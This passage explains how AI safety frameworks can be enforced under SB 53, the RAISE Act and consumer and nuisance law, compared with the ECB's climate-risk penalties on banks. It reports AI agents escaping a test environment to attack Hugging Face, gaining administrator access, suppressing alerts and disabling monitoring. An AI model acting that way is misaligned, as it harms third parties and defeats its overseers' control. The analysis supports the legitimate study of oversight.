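4. fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million for each one. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A watchdog or a hacked company can only pass its evidence to the attorney general, who decides whether to act. An employee can bring a separate case if the developer punishes them for reporting a danger.

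SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose the developer in the earlier example released its model after the first 50 attempts, although its framework called for tests with the best tools it had. The attorney general could treat the release as one violation and ask for up to $1 million, or count each day the model stayed on sale as a violation and ask for up to $90 million after three months. The developer would argue that legislators would have written "per day" if they had meant it. If the court counted one violation, a developer with $2 billion in revenue would pay at most 0.05% of that revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act.

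The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer whose model breaks into another company's servers may therefore not have to report it.

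SB 53 gives a company a defence for misleading statements if it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances, but it gives no such defence for breaking the framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that Nolan reported, OpenAI would therefore have to show that its reading of the framework was correct, not only that it acted in good faith.

SB 53 itself doesn't give anyone the power to order a developer to change its framework. The attorney general can recover penalties under it, and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but can't use them to act against the developer. After paying a penalty, a developer would still be free to weaken its framework.

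The attorney general needs another law to get an order. The obvious candidate is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that legislators deliberately wrote this law in broad terms. An attorney general can treat the breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice and ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. In the example, a judge could order the developer to repeat its tests with the best tools before it releases another model.

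SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework probably doesn't prevent the attorney general from also seeking an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, because that law's remedies add to those in other laws unless legislators expressly provide otherwise.

Changing the 60% threshold would be much harder. SB 53 doesn't forbid such a lenient threshold, so the attorney general would have to argue that selling a model under it is itself "unfair". A judge would then have to decide how much danger is acceptable.

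### New York's higher penalties and new office

New York's RAISE Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The version legislators first passed in 2025 set maximums of $10 million and $30 million. Here too, the attorney general has to sue. The Act has not taken effect yet, so nobody has tested it.

DIGIT, the office that will administer the Act, can write rules, and this power may matter more than the size of the penalties. For example, it could issue a rule that a framework describes its tests "in detail" only if it states the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools. A developer whose framework left these out would then be breaking the law, and the attorney general could sue. DIGIT could use such a rule to get every developer to improve its framework, even though the Act doesn't expressly let it order an individual developer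 to do so. A developer could challenge the rule in court by arguing that the Act doesn't authorise it.

DIGIT is part of the department that supervises New York's banks, but it can't use banking powers on AI developers. The department's power to discipline banks comes from banking law and from the licence banks need to do business. AI developers have to register but don't need a licence.

New York's attorney general can also ask a judge to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, a general provision. The case would be stronger against a developer that kept ignoring its framework after paying a penalty than against one that made a single bad release.

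### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains the full allegations.

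The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, but during experiments deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it uses in its public products. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were using other people's computers. In a separate incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

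OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The incidents may range from an agent visiting a website without permission to an agent stealing passwords.

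In one of its two claims, the state says that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public with promises of constant oversight and secure test environments, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The attorney general has to show that the promises were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone lost money because of them. OpenAI may answer that some of its statements were general descriptions of its aims, which is easier to argue about a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" than about a promise of constant oversight.

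The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. California courts ask whether the interference is substantial and whether the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The state argues that the harm is greater, because unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk.

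This claim looks harder to win. The known victims are particular organisations, including Hugging Face and the Australian government, and the danger to everyone else lies mostly in the future. OpenAI can argue that a hacked company should sue for its own losses. The state has a useful precedent in California's lead paint litigation, where courts held manufacturers responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. This may explain why the state stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly" and had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The lead paint case differs, however, because the paint was already in people's homes and making children ill.

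### What the court could order

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and give up its profits from the alleged misconduct, IBTimes UK reports. NPR describes the money he seeks as damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and equitable relief. Damages would compensate the victims, and Hugging Face would normally have to sue for its own.

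An order like this could cover more of the company's activities than a measure under the EU's AI Act, because the Unfair Competition Law and the law of nuisance lack the Act's exemption for research and testing. But OpenAI could obey the order without changing its safety framework.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But the court could also count violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a judge found that one million Californians had received a misleading promise from OpenAI, the maximum would be $2.5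 billion for each defendant. Judges also consider how serious the misconduct was and how much the company can afford, so they often impose less.

If OpenAI deliberately broke an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, it would face a further penalty of up to $6,000 for each violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so one lasting a year would bring a penalty of at most about $2.2 million. The judge could also hold the company in contempt, which is a greater threat because the judge can keep increasing the sanctions until the company obeys.

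The table compares the laws that the two states can use.

| Law | Who can sue | Maximum penalty | Can a judge order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Only through another law |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, through the Executive Law, if the violations are repeated or persistent |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general, local prosecutors, and anyone who lost money or property | $2,500 per violation, only in government cases | Yes |
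| Public nuisance in California | Authorised officials, and people with a special injury | None | Yes |

### The unanswered subpoenas

The California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office sued the company less than seven weeks later. The state says that OpenAI had by then sent only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

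OpenAI disputes that it hides things. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He also said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish a great deal about one attack and still refuse to hand over a list of the other incidents.

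An attorney general can't fine a company for an incomplete answer to a subpoena and must instead ask a judge to enforce it. The company risks punishment only if it then defies the judge. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a model provider directly. The lawsuit gives California another way to get the evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath. The state may therefore learn more about the 80 incidents from the case than it did from its investigation.

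Pusateri also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. NPR reported that Anthropic and Meta have found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. In September, Bonta had said that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so more suits may follow. Pusateri's objection wouldn't be a defence, because a practice can be unfair even if every competitor does the same, but it may influence the judge's view of what a reasonable developer would have done.

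In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofit organisations ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law, and they must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging. The defendants will probably argue that these organisations campaign against AI risks anyway.

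No court had ruled on the state's claims by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, which covered Bonta's newsletter from the following Sunday, also mentioned no ruling.

### Why SB 53 is missing from the title

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 within the unfair competition claim, as one of the laws that make OpenAI's conduct "unlawful". But it isn't bringing a separate claim under SB 53, even though the statute covers companies like OpenAI and had been in force for more than six months at the time of the attack.

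Some of the allegations are close to what SB 53 covers. The state says that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, which would be a violation if those policies are part of its published framework. However, a rule about how to isolate a test computer may be in an internal manual instead. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. That resembles the one kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require an injury, but the state would have to prove that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

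Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to show what an ambiguous clause in OpenAI's framework meant, or connect the attack on Hugging Face to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. It can also ask for an injunction, which isn't available under SB 53. But the penalty per violation is smaller, and the standard is less certain because the state has to persuade a judge that the testing was unreasonable.

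If the state wins this way, the ruling may do little to settle whether companies have to keep the promises in their frameworks. Other developers would learn that they need secure test environments, but not how a court would read a clause about "potential safeguards". But a win could weaken the incentive SB 53 gives companies to promise as little as possible. A developer with a vague framework would still have to test its models safely, because the court would judge its conduct against a standard the developer didn't write. The same would apply to smaller developers that don't have to publish a framework.

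The disadvantage is that developers find out what the standard is only after something has gone wrong. A judge rules on one set of facts, and the ruling may come years after the company has replaced the model and the test environment. States may also reach different results. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the dangers of ChatGPT. The suit relied on similar general laws, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Associated Press counted at least eight states that had sued over the chatbot before California did.

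Bonta also has influence over OpenAI because he was one of the officials who cleared its restructuring in 2025, and he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company. These included an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a report by Politico. The agreement is the closest California has come to the binding commitments in the AI Act, because OpenAI accepted specific duties in a negotiation with an official. But Bonta had a say only because a nonprofit controls OpenAI and he oversees charities in California, so he has no such influence over Google or Meta.

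### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC, which sent OpenAI and Anthropic its demands for information in October, can hold its own hearing and then order a company to change a practice. State attorneys general lack this power. The company has to go to an appeals court to overturn the order. Most companies settle before that and accept a consent order, which often lasts 20 years. Such an order can require a company to set up a security programme and have outsiders assess it regularly.

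The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can seek a penalty of up to just over $50,000 for each violation of a final order, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The maximum for a single continuing violation is therefore a little over $18 million a year, though a court can impose less. That maximum is far higher than the $6,000 a day under California's law, but a frontier developer could still afford it.

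To get an order, the FTC has to prove that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefits outweigh. Deception is easier to prove than unfairness if a company made a clear promise and broke it, but a cautiously worded safety framework would contain few such promises. The FTC also has to word its orders carefully, since judges set one aside as too vague in the LabMD case.

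### The White House accord and the threat to state laws

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is nonbinding, according to NPR, so nobody can sue a company simply for ignoring it. But if a company falsely tells its customers that an outside auditor checks its controls, the FTC or a state could call that statement deceptive.

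Congress could go further and pass a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state AI laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but dropped the idea in July, after opposition from Bonta and others. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes that opposition. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the department would have to persuade a judge that SB 53, for example, conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

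California's case against OpenAI might survive pre-emption even if SB 53 did not. The version of the ban that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI the same way as comparable technology. Under a similar exemption, the state could argue that unfair competition and public nuisance laws apply to any business. OpenAI would reply that an injunction on how to test frontier models is in effect AI regulation. That argument would have some force against an order that prescribes a particular test environment, but much less against a penalty for misleading the public.

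## How the European Central Bank enforced its climate-risk expectations

By December 2026, as far as is publicly known, no authority had compelled an AI developer to correct its safety framework. The European Central Bank (ECB) has compelled banks to correct a comparable document, the analysis of their own climate risks. It published a non-binding guide in 2020, and in 2025 it charged a bank a penalty for each day its analysis was overdue. It penalised a second bank in February 2026. The ECB directly supervises about 110 banks, and all the others satisfied it without paying a penalty.

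### From a guide to deadlines

Climate change can cost a bank money in two main ways. Supervisors call the first physical risk, such as a flood destroying houses that secure the bank's mortgages. They call the second transition risk, such as a carbon tax bankrupting a cement maker that owes the bank money. The ECB's November 2020 guide set out 13 expectations for how banks should manage and disclose these and other environmental risks.

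In 2021 the ECB asked banks to grade themselves against the guide and send in plans for improvement. The 112 banks rated about 90% of their practices as only partly in line with the expectations, or not at all. About half expected climate and environmental risks to have a material effect on them within a few years. Others thought they were not exposed, and the ECB found serious weaknesses in how every one of them had reached that conclusion.

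The ECB ran two larger exercises in 2022. In a climate stress test of 104 banks, about 60% had no framework of their own for testing how climate scenarios would affect them, and only about a fifth considered climate risk when granting loans. The ECB and national supervisors also reviewed the practices of 186 banks, 107 of them under the ECB's direct supervision. Most had at least basic practices in most areas, but 96% had blind spots in identifying their risks, such as an important industry or region they had not examined.

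According to an ECB press release (2026), every bank the ECB directly supervises then received a feedback letter with its own staggered timetable. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the Supervisory Board that prepares the ECB's decisions on banks, explained in *Preparing for the next decade of European banking supervision* (2024) that the ECB based the deadlines on what the banks themselves considered reasonable. The table shows the three final dates and how many banks later received a binding decision because they fell short. The counts come from Elderson's *Interview with Bloomberg* (2026).

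| Deadline | What a bank had to have in place | Binding decisions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An adequate materiality assessment | 22 |
| End of 2023 | Climate and environmental risks included in governance, strategy and risk management | 9 |
| End of 2024 | All remaining expectations, including climate risk in capital planning and stress tests | 1 |

Both penalties concerned the first item. Elderson called it "foundational", since a bank can't sensibly manage its climate risks before it knows which ones matter.

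### What a materiality assessment has to show

A materiality assessment is a bank's documented analysis of which climate and environmental risks matter to its business. The bank lists the events that could hurt it, traces how each would lead to losses, and explains why it considers the result important or not. According to *From Bark to Bite* (2026), a blog post by ESG Book, which sells climate data to banks, the ECB wants this analysis to cover credit, market, liquidity and other types of risk, across different regions and over the short, medium and long term. It also wants banks to look at their gross exposure, before they deduct insurance and other protection.

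An assessment that considers only a banking group as a whole can miss a risk concentrated in one subsidiary. Suppose a group has lent €200 billion, including €4 billion to farms in a region running short of water. The farm loans are 2% of its lending, so the group might call the risk immaterial. But if a regional subsidiary with a €10 billion loan book made all of those loans, a long drought would threaten 40% of the subsidiary's lending.

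To find the problem, the bank needs to know where each farm is and where it gets its water. Small businesses rarely publish this information, so the bank may have to ask its customers one by one. It may still conclude that the risk is small, for instance because most of the farms have their own reservoirs. A supervisor who disagrees can then challenge the bank's evidence and reasoning.

### Binding decisions

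Most banks had made good progress by March 2023, the deadline in the ECB's feedback letters. Before the ECB could penalise the rest for missing that deadline, it had to address a binding decision to each of them, which meant giving them more time, as Elderson admitted to Bloomberg. ABANCA, a mid-sized Spanish bank, received its decision on 1 December 2023, and Crédit Agricole, one of Europe's largest banking groups, received its decision on 8 February 2024. Each then had just under four months to comply, until about a year after the original deadline.

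The published counts of these decisions differ slightly. In June 2024 Elderson said 23 banks had received binding decisions about the first deadline, and 18 of them would face penalties if they missed the new date. In 2026 he gave the number of banks as 22. Central Banking's *Lawsuits looming against ECB's climate policy, expert says* reported a total of 31 decisions in 2025, which matches the 22 and nine in the table, before the last decision. But it describes all 31 as carrying a potential penalty, which is hard to reconcile with Elderson's statement that 18 of the 23 banks faced one.

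A binding decision needs a legal duty behind it, and the guide could not supply one. Elderson pointed to the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU law that obliges banks to have a regular process for identifying all their material risks. Article 16 of the SSM Regulation, which made the ECB a bank supervisor, lets it impose "qualitative requirements" on a bank whose governance or risk management is weak. (SSM stands for Single Supervisory Mechanism, the system through which the ECB and national authorities supervise banks.)

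The key sentence of both decisions closely follows the wording of these two laws. It required each bank to "reinforce" its identification of the material risks to which it "is or might be exposed". The verb matches Article 16, which refers to reinforcing a bank's processes, and the second phrase matches the directive, which refers to risks that banks "are or might be exposed to". The ECB could therefore say that it was applying a general duty to a new kind of risk, although that part of the directive did not mention climate at the time. The ECB had already explained to banks in its guide how it understood the duty.

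The AI Office has a weaker starting point, because the AI Act has no clear equivalent of Article 16.

A bank can comment on the facts and findings before the ECB adopts a decision about it. Elderson said these comments had sometimes led the ECB to turn a requirement into a recommendation or extend a deadline. He also stressed that the ECB doesn't have to climb its "escalation ladder" one step at a time. If a problem is serious enough, it can use an intrusive measure early. The ECB moved slowly on climate risk because the subject was new and banks needed time to find data and hire people who understood it.

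### How the daily penalty works

Under the binding decisions for ABANCA and Crédit Agricole, periodic penalty payments would accrue if either bank missed its new deadline. The ECB can impose these payments under Article 18(7) of the SSM Regulation. Ugena (2025), in *ECB's enforcement framework*, describes them as particularly useful when a bank withholds information or fails to correct a weakness in its risk controls by an agreed date. Ugena, a deputy head of the ECB's legal services, was giving his own views.

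The ECB may charge up to 5% of a bank's average daily turnover for each day of the breach, for no more than six months:

maximum penalty = 5% × (annual turnover ÷ 365) × days in breach

The daily rate equals the AI Act's maximum for AI systems, but the time limit caps the total. A bank with an annual turnover of €2 billion could owe about €50 million after six months, or 2.5% of that turnover.

The six months begin on the date named in the ECB's decision. That date can't be earlier than the day the ECB gave the bank its reasons in writing, according to Better Regulation's *Article 129 Procedural rules applicable to periodic penalty payments* (2014). The ECB therefore can't charge a bank for the months when the bank had only a guide or an informal warning. If the bank is still in breach after six months, the ECB can take further action.

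Mondaq's *ECB Sanctions For Failure To Comply With Climate Stress Tests* gives a much lower limit of €10,000 a day. This is the ECB's general limit, which appears in Better Regulation's *Article 2 Sanctions* and applies unless a more specific rule says otherwise. Article 4a of the same regulation sets the 5% limit for banking supervision. Crédit Agricole's penalty was about €100,700 a day, so the ECB evidently did not consider itself bound by the lower limit.

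The ECB can also impose an ordinary sanction, which punishes a bank for a breach even if the breach has ended. The sanction can reach 10% of annual turnover, or twice the profit the bank made or the loss it avoided from the breach. An investigating unit independent of the bank's usual supervisors must examine the case first. The ECB can impose periodic penalties without that step because they are meant to make the bank comply, but the bank still has the right to be heard and to see the file.

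ABANCA has had to pay both a sanction and a penalty. In December 2022 the ECB imposed a sanction of €3,145,000 on the bank for failing to report a significant cyber incident within the two hours required by an earlier decision, according to the ECB's notice, *Imposition of an administrative penalty on ABANCA Corporación Bancaria, S.A* (2022). That sanction was almost 17 times the penalty ABANCA later paid for being more than two months late with its climate assessment.

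### ABANCA and Crédit Agricole

On 10 November 2025 the ECB (2025) announced that ABANCA had to pay €187,650 in periodic penalties because it had not sufficiently assessed and documented in time how material its climate and environmental risks were. Earlier that year, René Smits, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Amsterdam, had told Central Banking that the ECB had never used periodic penalties before, although the law had allowed them for years.

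The ECB decided Crédit Agricole's penalty on 3 February 2026 and published it ten days later. The two announcements have nearly the same wording.

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Full days in breach | 65 | 75 |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Average per day | About €2,900 | About €100,700 |

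Crédit Agricole paid about 40 times as much as ABANCA. The ten extra days explain little of the difference, since its average daily penalty was about 35 times as high. In its formal notice, *Overall amount of periodic penalty payments to be paid by Crédit Agricole* (2026), the ECB says it particularly considered how material the infringement was, how long it lasted, and the bank's average daily turnover, including its subsidiaries. The two banks had missed the same requirement, so turnover must account for most of the gap. Crédit Agricole has roughly 30 times ABANCA's assets, and a similar difference in turnover would produce a gap of about this size. The ECB has published neither the turnover figures it used nor the percentage it charged, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

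Both penalties were far below the limit. ESG Book estimates that Crédit Agricole could have owed close to €1 billion for a full six months, and that the ECB charged it about a fiftieth of the maximum daily rate. At the revenue used in that estimate, the group takes in the amount of its €7.55 million penalty in less than two hours. ABANCA's penalty of €2,900 a day may have been less than the cost of the extra staff or consultants it would have needed to finish on time. A bank that had known the rate in advance could have decided that finishing late was cheaper.

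The penalties also came too late to speed up compliance. Counting from the deadlines, ABANCA's breach ended in early June 2024 and Crédit Agricole's in mid-August. The ECB settled ABANCA's penalty in October 2025, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. Each bank learned the amount of its penalty about a year and a half after it had complied.

The threat may still have worked on the others. Elderson told Bloomberg that all but two of the 22 banks in the first group delivered within the extended period, and he sees this as proof that gradual escalation works. The figures fit that view, but all of these banks also got more time and a precise list of what was missing, and no comparable group got that help without a formal decision. The banks also knew that the ECB considers the quality of their risk management when it sets their capital requirements. For a large bank, higher requirements could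 easily cost more than €7.55 million.

Elderson also said that more than 90% of banks now consider climate and nature-related risks material, compared with about half in 2021. Many probably found risks they had overlooked. Others may have reported material risks because doing so draws fewer questions from the ECB than reporting none. The percentage alone can't show how much of the change came from better analysis.

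### Was it only a matter of timing?

Crédit Agricole told ESG Today that it could not understand "a purely administrative penalty" (*ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*). The bank said the decision concerned only how quickly it had responded to one requirement. It also said the ECB had acknowledged that such a detailed request was hard to answer on that schedule, and had confirmed that the bank eventually met all its requirements. The ECB's announcement mentions no such acknowledgement.

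The bank is partly right. The ECB charged it penalties for 75 days and stopped when the bank's climate-risk assessment was good enough. The ECB did not accuse the bank of reckless lending or of breaking its climate commitments, and it set no limit on how much the bank may lend to oil companies.

But the deadline was for an adequate assessment, and the ECB found that Crédit Agricole had not "sufficiently" assessed the materiality of its risks by then. A bank can't meet such a deadline just by submitting whatever it has. The formal notice calls the infringement temporary but material, because in the meantime the bank lacked an appropriate basis for identifying whether it faced material climate and environmental risks.

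The same reasoning answers another of the bank's arguments. In Space Daily's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures*, Crédit Agricole says that climate risk "is immaterial at the Credit Agricole group level" and that the level of detail the ECB wanted took extensive work. The bank may be right about the size of the risk. But in the drought example, the problem was invisible at group level, and a bank has to do the detailed work before it can rely on the average. The ECB never claimed that Crédit Agricole had taken on too much climate risk, though the bank's statement would be a good defence against that claim.

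The ECB has not published the full decisions of 2023 and 2024, so outsiders don't know what was missing from either assessment or how clearly the ECB had described what it wanted. ESG Book writes that both banks lacked the necessary data, which is plausible, but the company sells software for collecting such data. It also notes that Crédit Agricole was considered a leader on climate at the time, with 2030 targets for ten high-emission sectors and board-level attention to its commitments. However, a supervisor can't use targets for changing the bank's lending to determine how much it could lose in a drought.

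In both cases, the ECB penalised a bank for not completing an adequate analysis by a deadline, regardless of how much risk the bank had taken on. Mondaq's briefing describes the same approach to climate stress tests, where the ECB doesn't punish a bank for a bad result but can act if the bank delivers its data late or fails to build a testing framework that a decision requires. The ECB could enforce the requirement without first agreeing with either bank on a figure for its climate risk, but it still had to judge whether the analysis was good enough.

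That judgement is the part a bank would most likely challenge. A date is easy to prove, but "sufficiently" is open to argument, especially when the supervisor decides both what counts as sufficient and how many days the bank fell short.

### Could the banks have gone to court?

A bank that disagrees with an ECB decision can ask the Administrative Board of Review, an internal panel, to review it. The bank can also sue in the EU courts, with or without going to the panel first. The courts can annul a penalty or change its amount.

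Smits described two arguments a bank might try. The first is that the ECB has no power to dictate how a bank includes climate risk in its risk management, a view he does not share. The second is that the ECB failed to consult the bank properly before imposing the penalty. Jones Day's *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* describes the threshold for a successful challenge as high. The law firm adds that cases are particularly complex when a binding measure stems from non-binding guidance, because the bank has to show where the supervisor exceeded its mandate or broke a higher-ranking law.

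A company normally has two months to challenge an EU decision in court, plus ten days to allow for its distance from the court in Luxembourg. A bank that waits for the penalty before it sues will generally be too late to argue that the requirement itself was unlawful. It can still dispute whether it met the requirement, how many days it was late, and how much it should pay.

In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled ECB supervisory decisions that had required banks to deduct certain payment commitments from their capital. According to Elderson, the court objected that the ECB had not examined how each bank was already managing the risk. The ECB then carried out those individual assessments and issued new decisions, which the court upheld. If the ECB had sent 22 banks climate decisions that simply repeated the guide, those decisions would have had the same weakness. The published announcements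 mention bank-specific timetables, but they don't show how far the ECB tailored the requirements.

There is no public report that Crédit Agricole has sued, and none of the coverage of ABANCA's penalty mentions a lawsuit. Peters & Peters' *Crédit Agricole fined by ECB for climate risk failings* (2026) lists the matter as "New, Ongoing", but the entry dates from the announcement and says only that the bank may sue. The normal deadline for a direct court challenge had passed by late April 2026. Either bank could still have asked for an internal review, which the ECB does not announce. Such a review ends in a new decision that the bank can challenge in court. Smits suspected in 2025 that some banks had already gone to the review board or were preparing lawsuits over their binding decisions.

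ABANCA had little reason to sue over €187,650, which may well have been less than its legal costs. Crédit Agricole had more money at stake, but a case would have kept its climate analysis in the news, and the same supervisors would still have been overseeing the bank. A higher court might also not have agreed that the penalty was too high, since it was far below the limit. As a result, no court has yet decided whether the ECB may penalise a bank for an inadequate climate assessment.

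### After the first two penalties

ESG Book still counted only two climate penalties in July 2026, and nobody appears to have reported a third since. More could follow, because Elderson said in February that the ECB was still assessing the banks that had received the ten decisions over the second and third deadlines. Those deadlines covered areas such as governance, strategy and stress testing. It may be harder to say on which day a bank did enough in these areas, because it has to keep including climate risk in its strategy, whereas it can finish an assessment and submit it.

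The ECB has also become more selective about which findings it pursues. Banks complained that it gave them so many findings that they couldn't tell which to correct first, and Elderson accepted that the complaint was fair "to a certain extent". Supervisors now sort their findings into four categories and actively follow up only the two most serious. In the same interview, he said the ECB was considering whether to shorten or withdraw some of its guides and make it clearer that they are not binding.

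He called periodic penalties "neither imminent nor excluded" for the many banks that still can't combine data on their risks quickly and reliably, years after the ECB first asked them to. Ugena wants the ECB to use these penalties more often, partly because of the bank failures of March 2023. After those failures, several official reviews urged supervisors to act sooner on weaknesses they already knew about.

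## How supervisors review and correct banks' transition plans

The European Central Bank's first two climate penalties concerned analyses of risk. Since January 2026, EU law has also required banks to set out how they will address the risks that matter, in a plan with targets and dates. This transition plan is the closest thing in banking to a safety framework, because the company writes its own document about future dangers and a supervisor judges whether it is good enough. The law expressly empowers bank supervisors to have the plan strengthened, whereas the AI Act gives the European Commission no such express power over a developer's framework.

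### What the directive requires

The Capital Requirements Directive is the EU's main law on how banks are governed and supervised. Its 2024 revision, *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (CRD VI), covers environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks, though supervisors have so far worked mostly on climate and environmental risks.

Article 76 of the text adopted by the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament requires a bank's board to develop plans with "quantifiable targets" for the financial risks that environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors create. These include risks from the economy's move towards climate neutrality, the EU's goal of no net greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The board must monitor whether the bank carries out the plans. When the bank sets targets, it must consider the latest reports of the EU's scientific advisory board on climate change. If the bank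 also publishes a sustainability report, the business changes described in its plans must be consistent with those in the report.

Article 87a adds a long-term horizon of at least ten years. Banks must test how they would cope under both a baseline and an adverse scenario. These scenarios must build on those of international organisations, so banks can't invent a mild adverse scenario.

Member states have to write a directive into national law before an authority can enforce it against a bank. The deadline for CRD VI was 10 January 2026, according to CMS's *The management of ESG risks by credit institutions pursuant to CRD VI*. Germany published its law on 30 March. In the Netherlands, most of the new rules would take effect only on 11 July, according to VBK's *CRD VI brings ESG risks into the heart of banking supervision*. Until then, the ECB could rely on banks' older, general duty to manage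 their risks, as it did with ABANCA and Crédit Agricole, but it had no firm basis for demanding a transition plan from a Dutch bank.

### What a plan has to contain

The directive leaves the details to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the agency that writes common rules for EU bank supervisors. Its guidelines, published in January 2025, have applied since 11 January 2026, but small, simple banks have an extra year. Banks and supervisors must make every effort to follow the guidelines, though they don't bind a bank the way a law does.

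Suppose a bank has lent €5 billion to cement makers, which emit an average of 700 kg of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement. The table shows how the main parts of a plan might apply to these loans.

| Part of the plan | What the guidelines call for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons | Short, medium and long term, with milestones | Steps for 2028, 2030 and 2036 |
| Targets | Figures and dates tied to the bank's material risks | Clients' average falls to 560 kg by 2030 |
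| Metrics | Regular measurements, with a minimum set for large banks | Clients' emissions per tonne, measured every year |
| Governance | Board oversight and clear responsibilities | The head of corporate lending owns the target, and internal audit checks the figures |
| Client engagement | Talks with exposed clients and a response if they fall behind | Every cement maker shows the bank an investment plan by 2027 |

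A bank that engages with its clients learns things it can't get from published data, such as whether a cement maker has ordered a cleaner kiln or only announced one. If a client has no convincing plan, the bank can charge more interest, lend for a shorter period or, as a last resort, stop lending.

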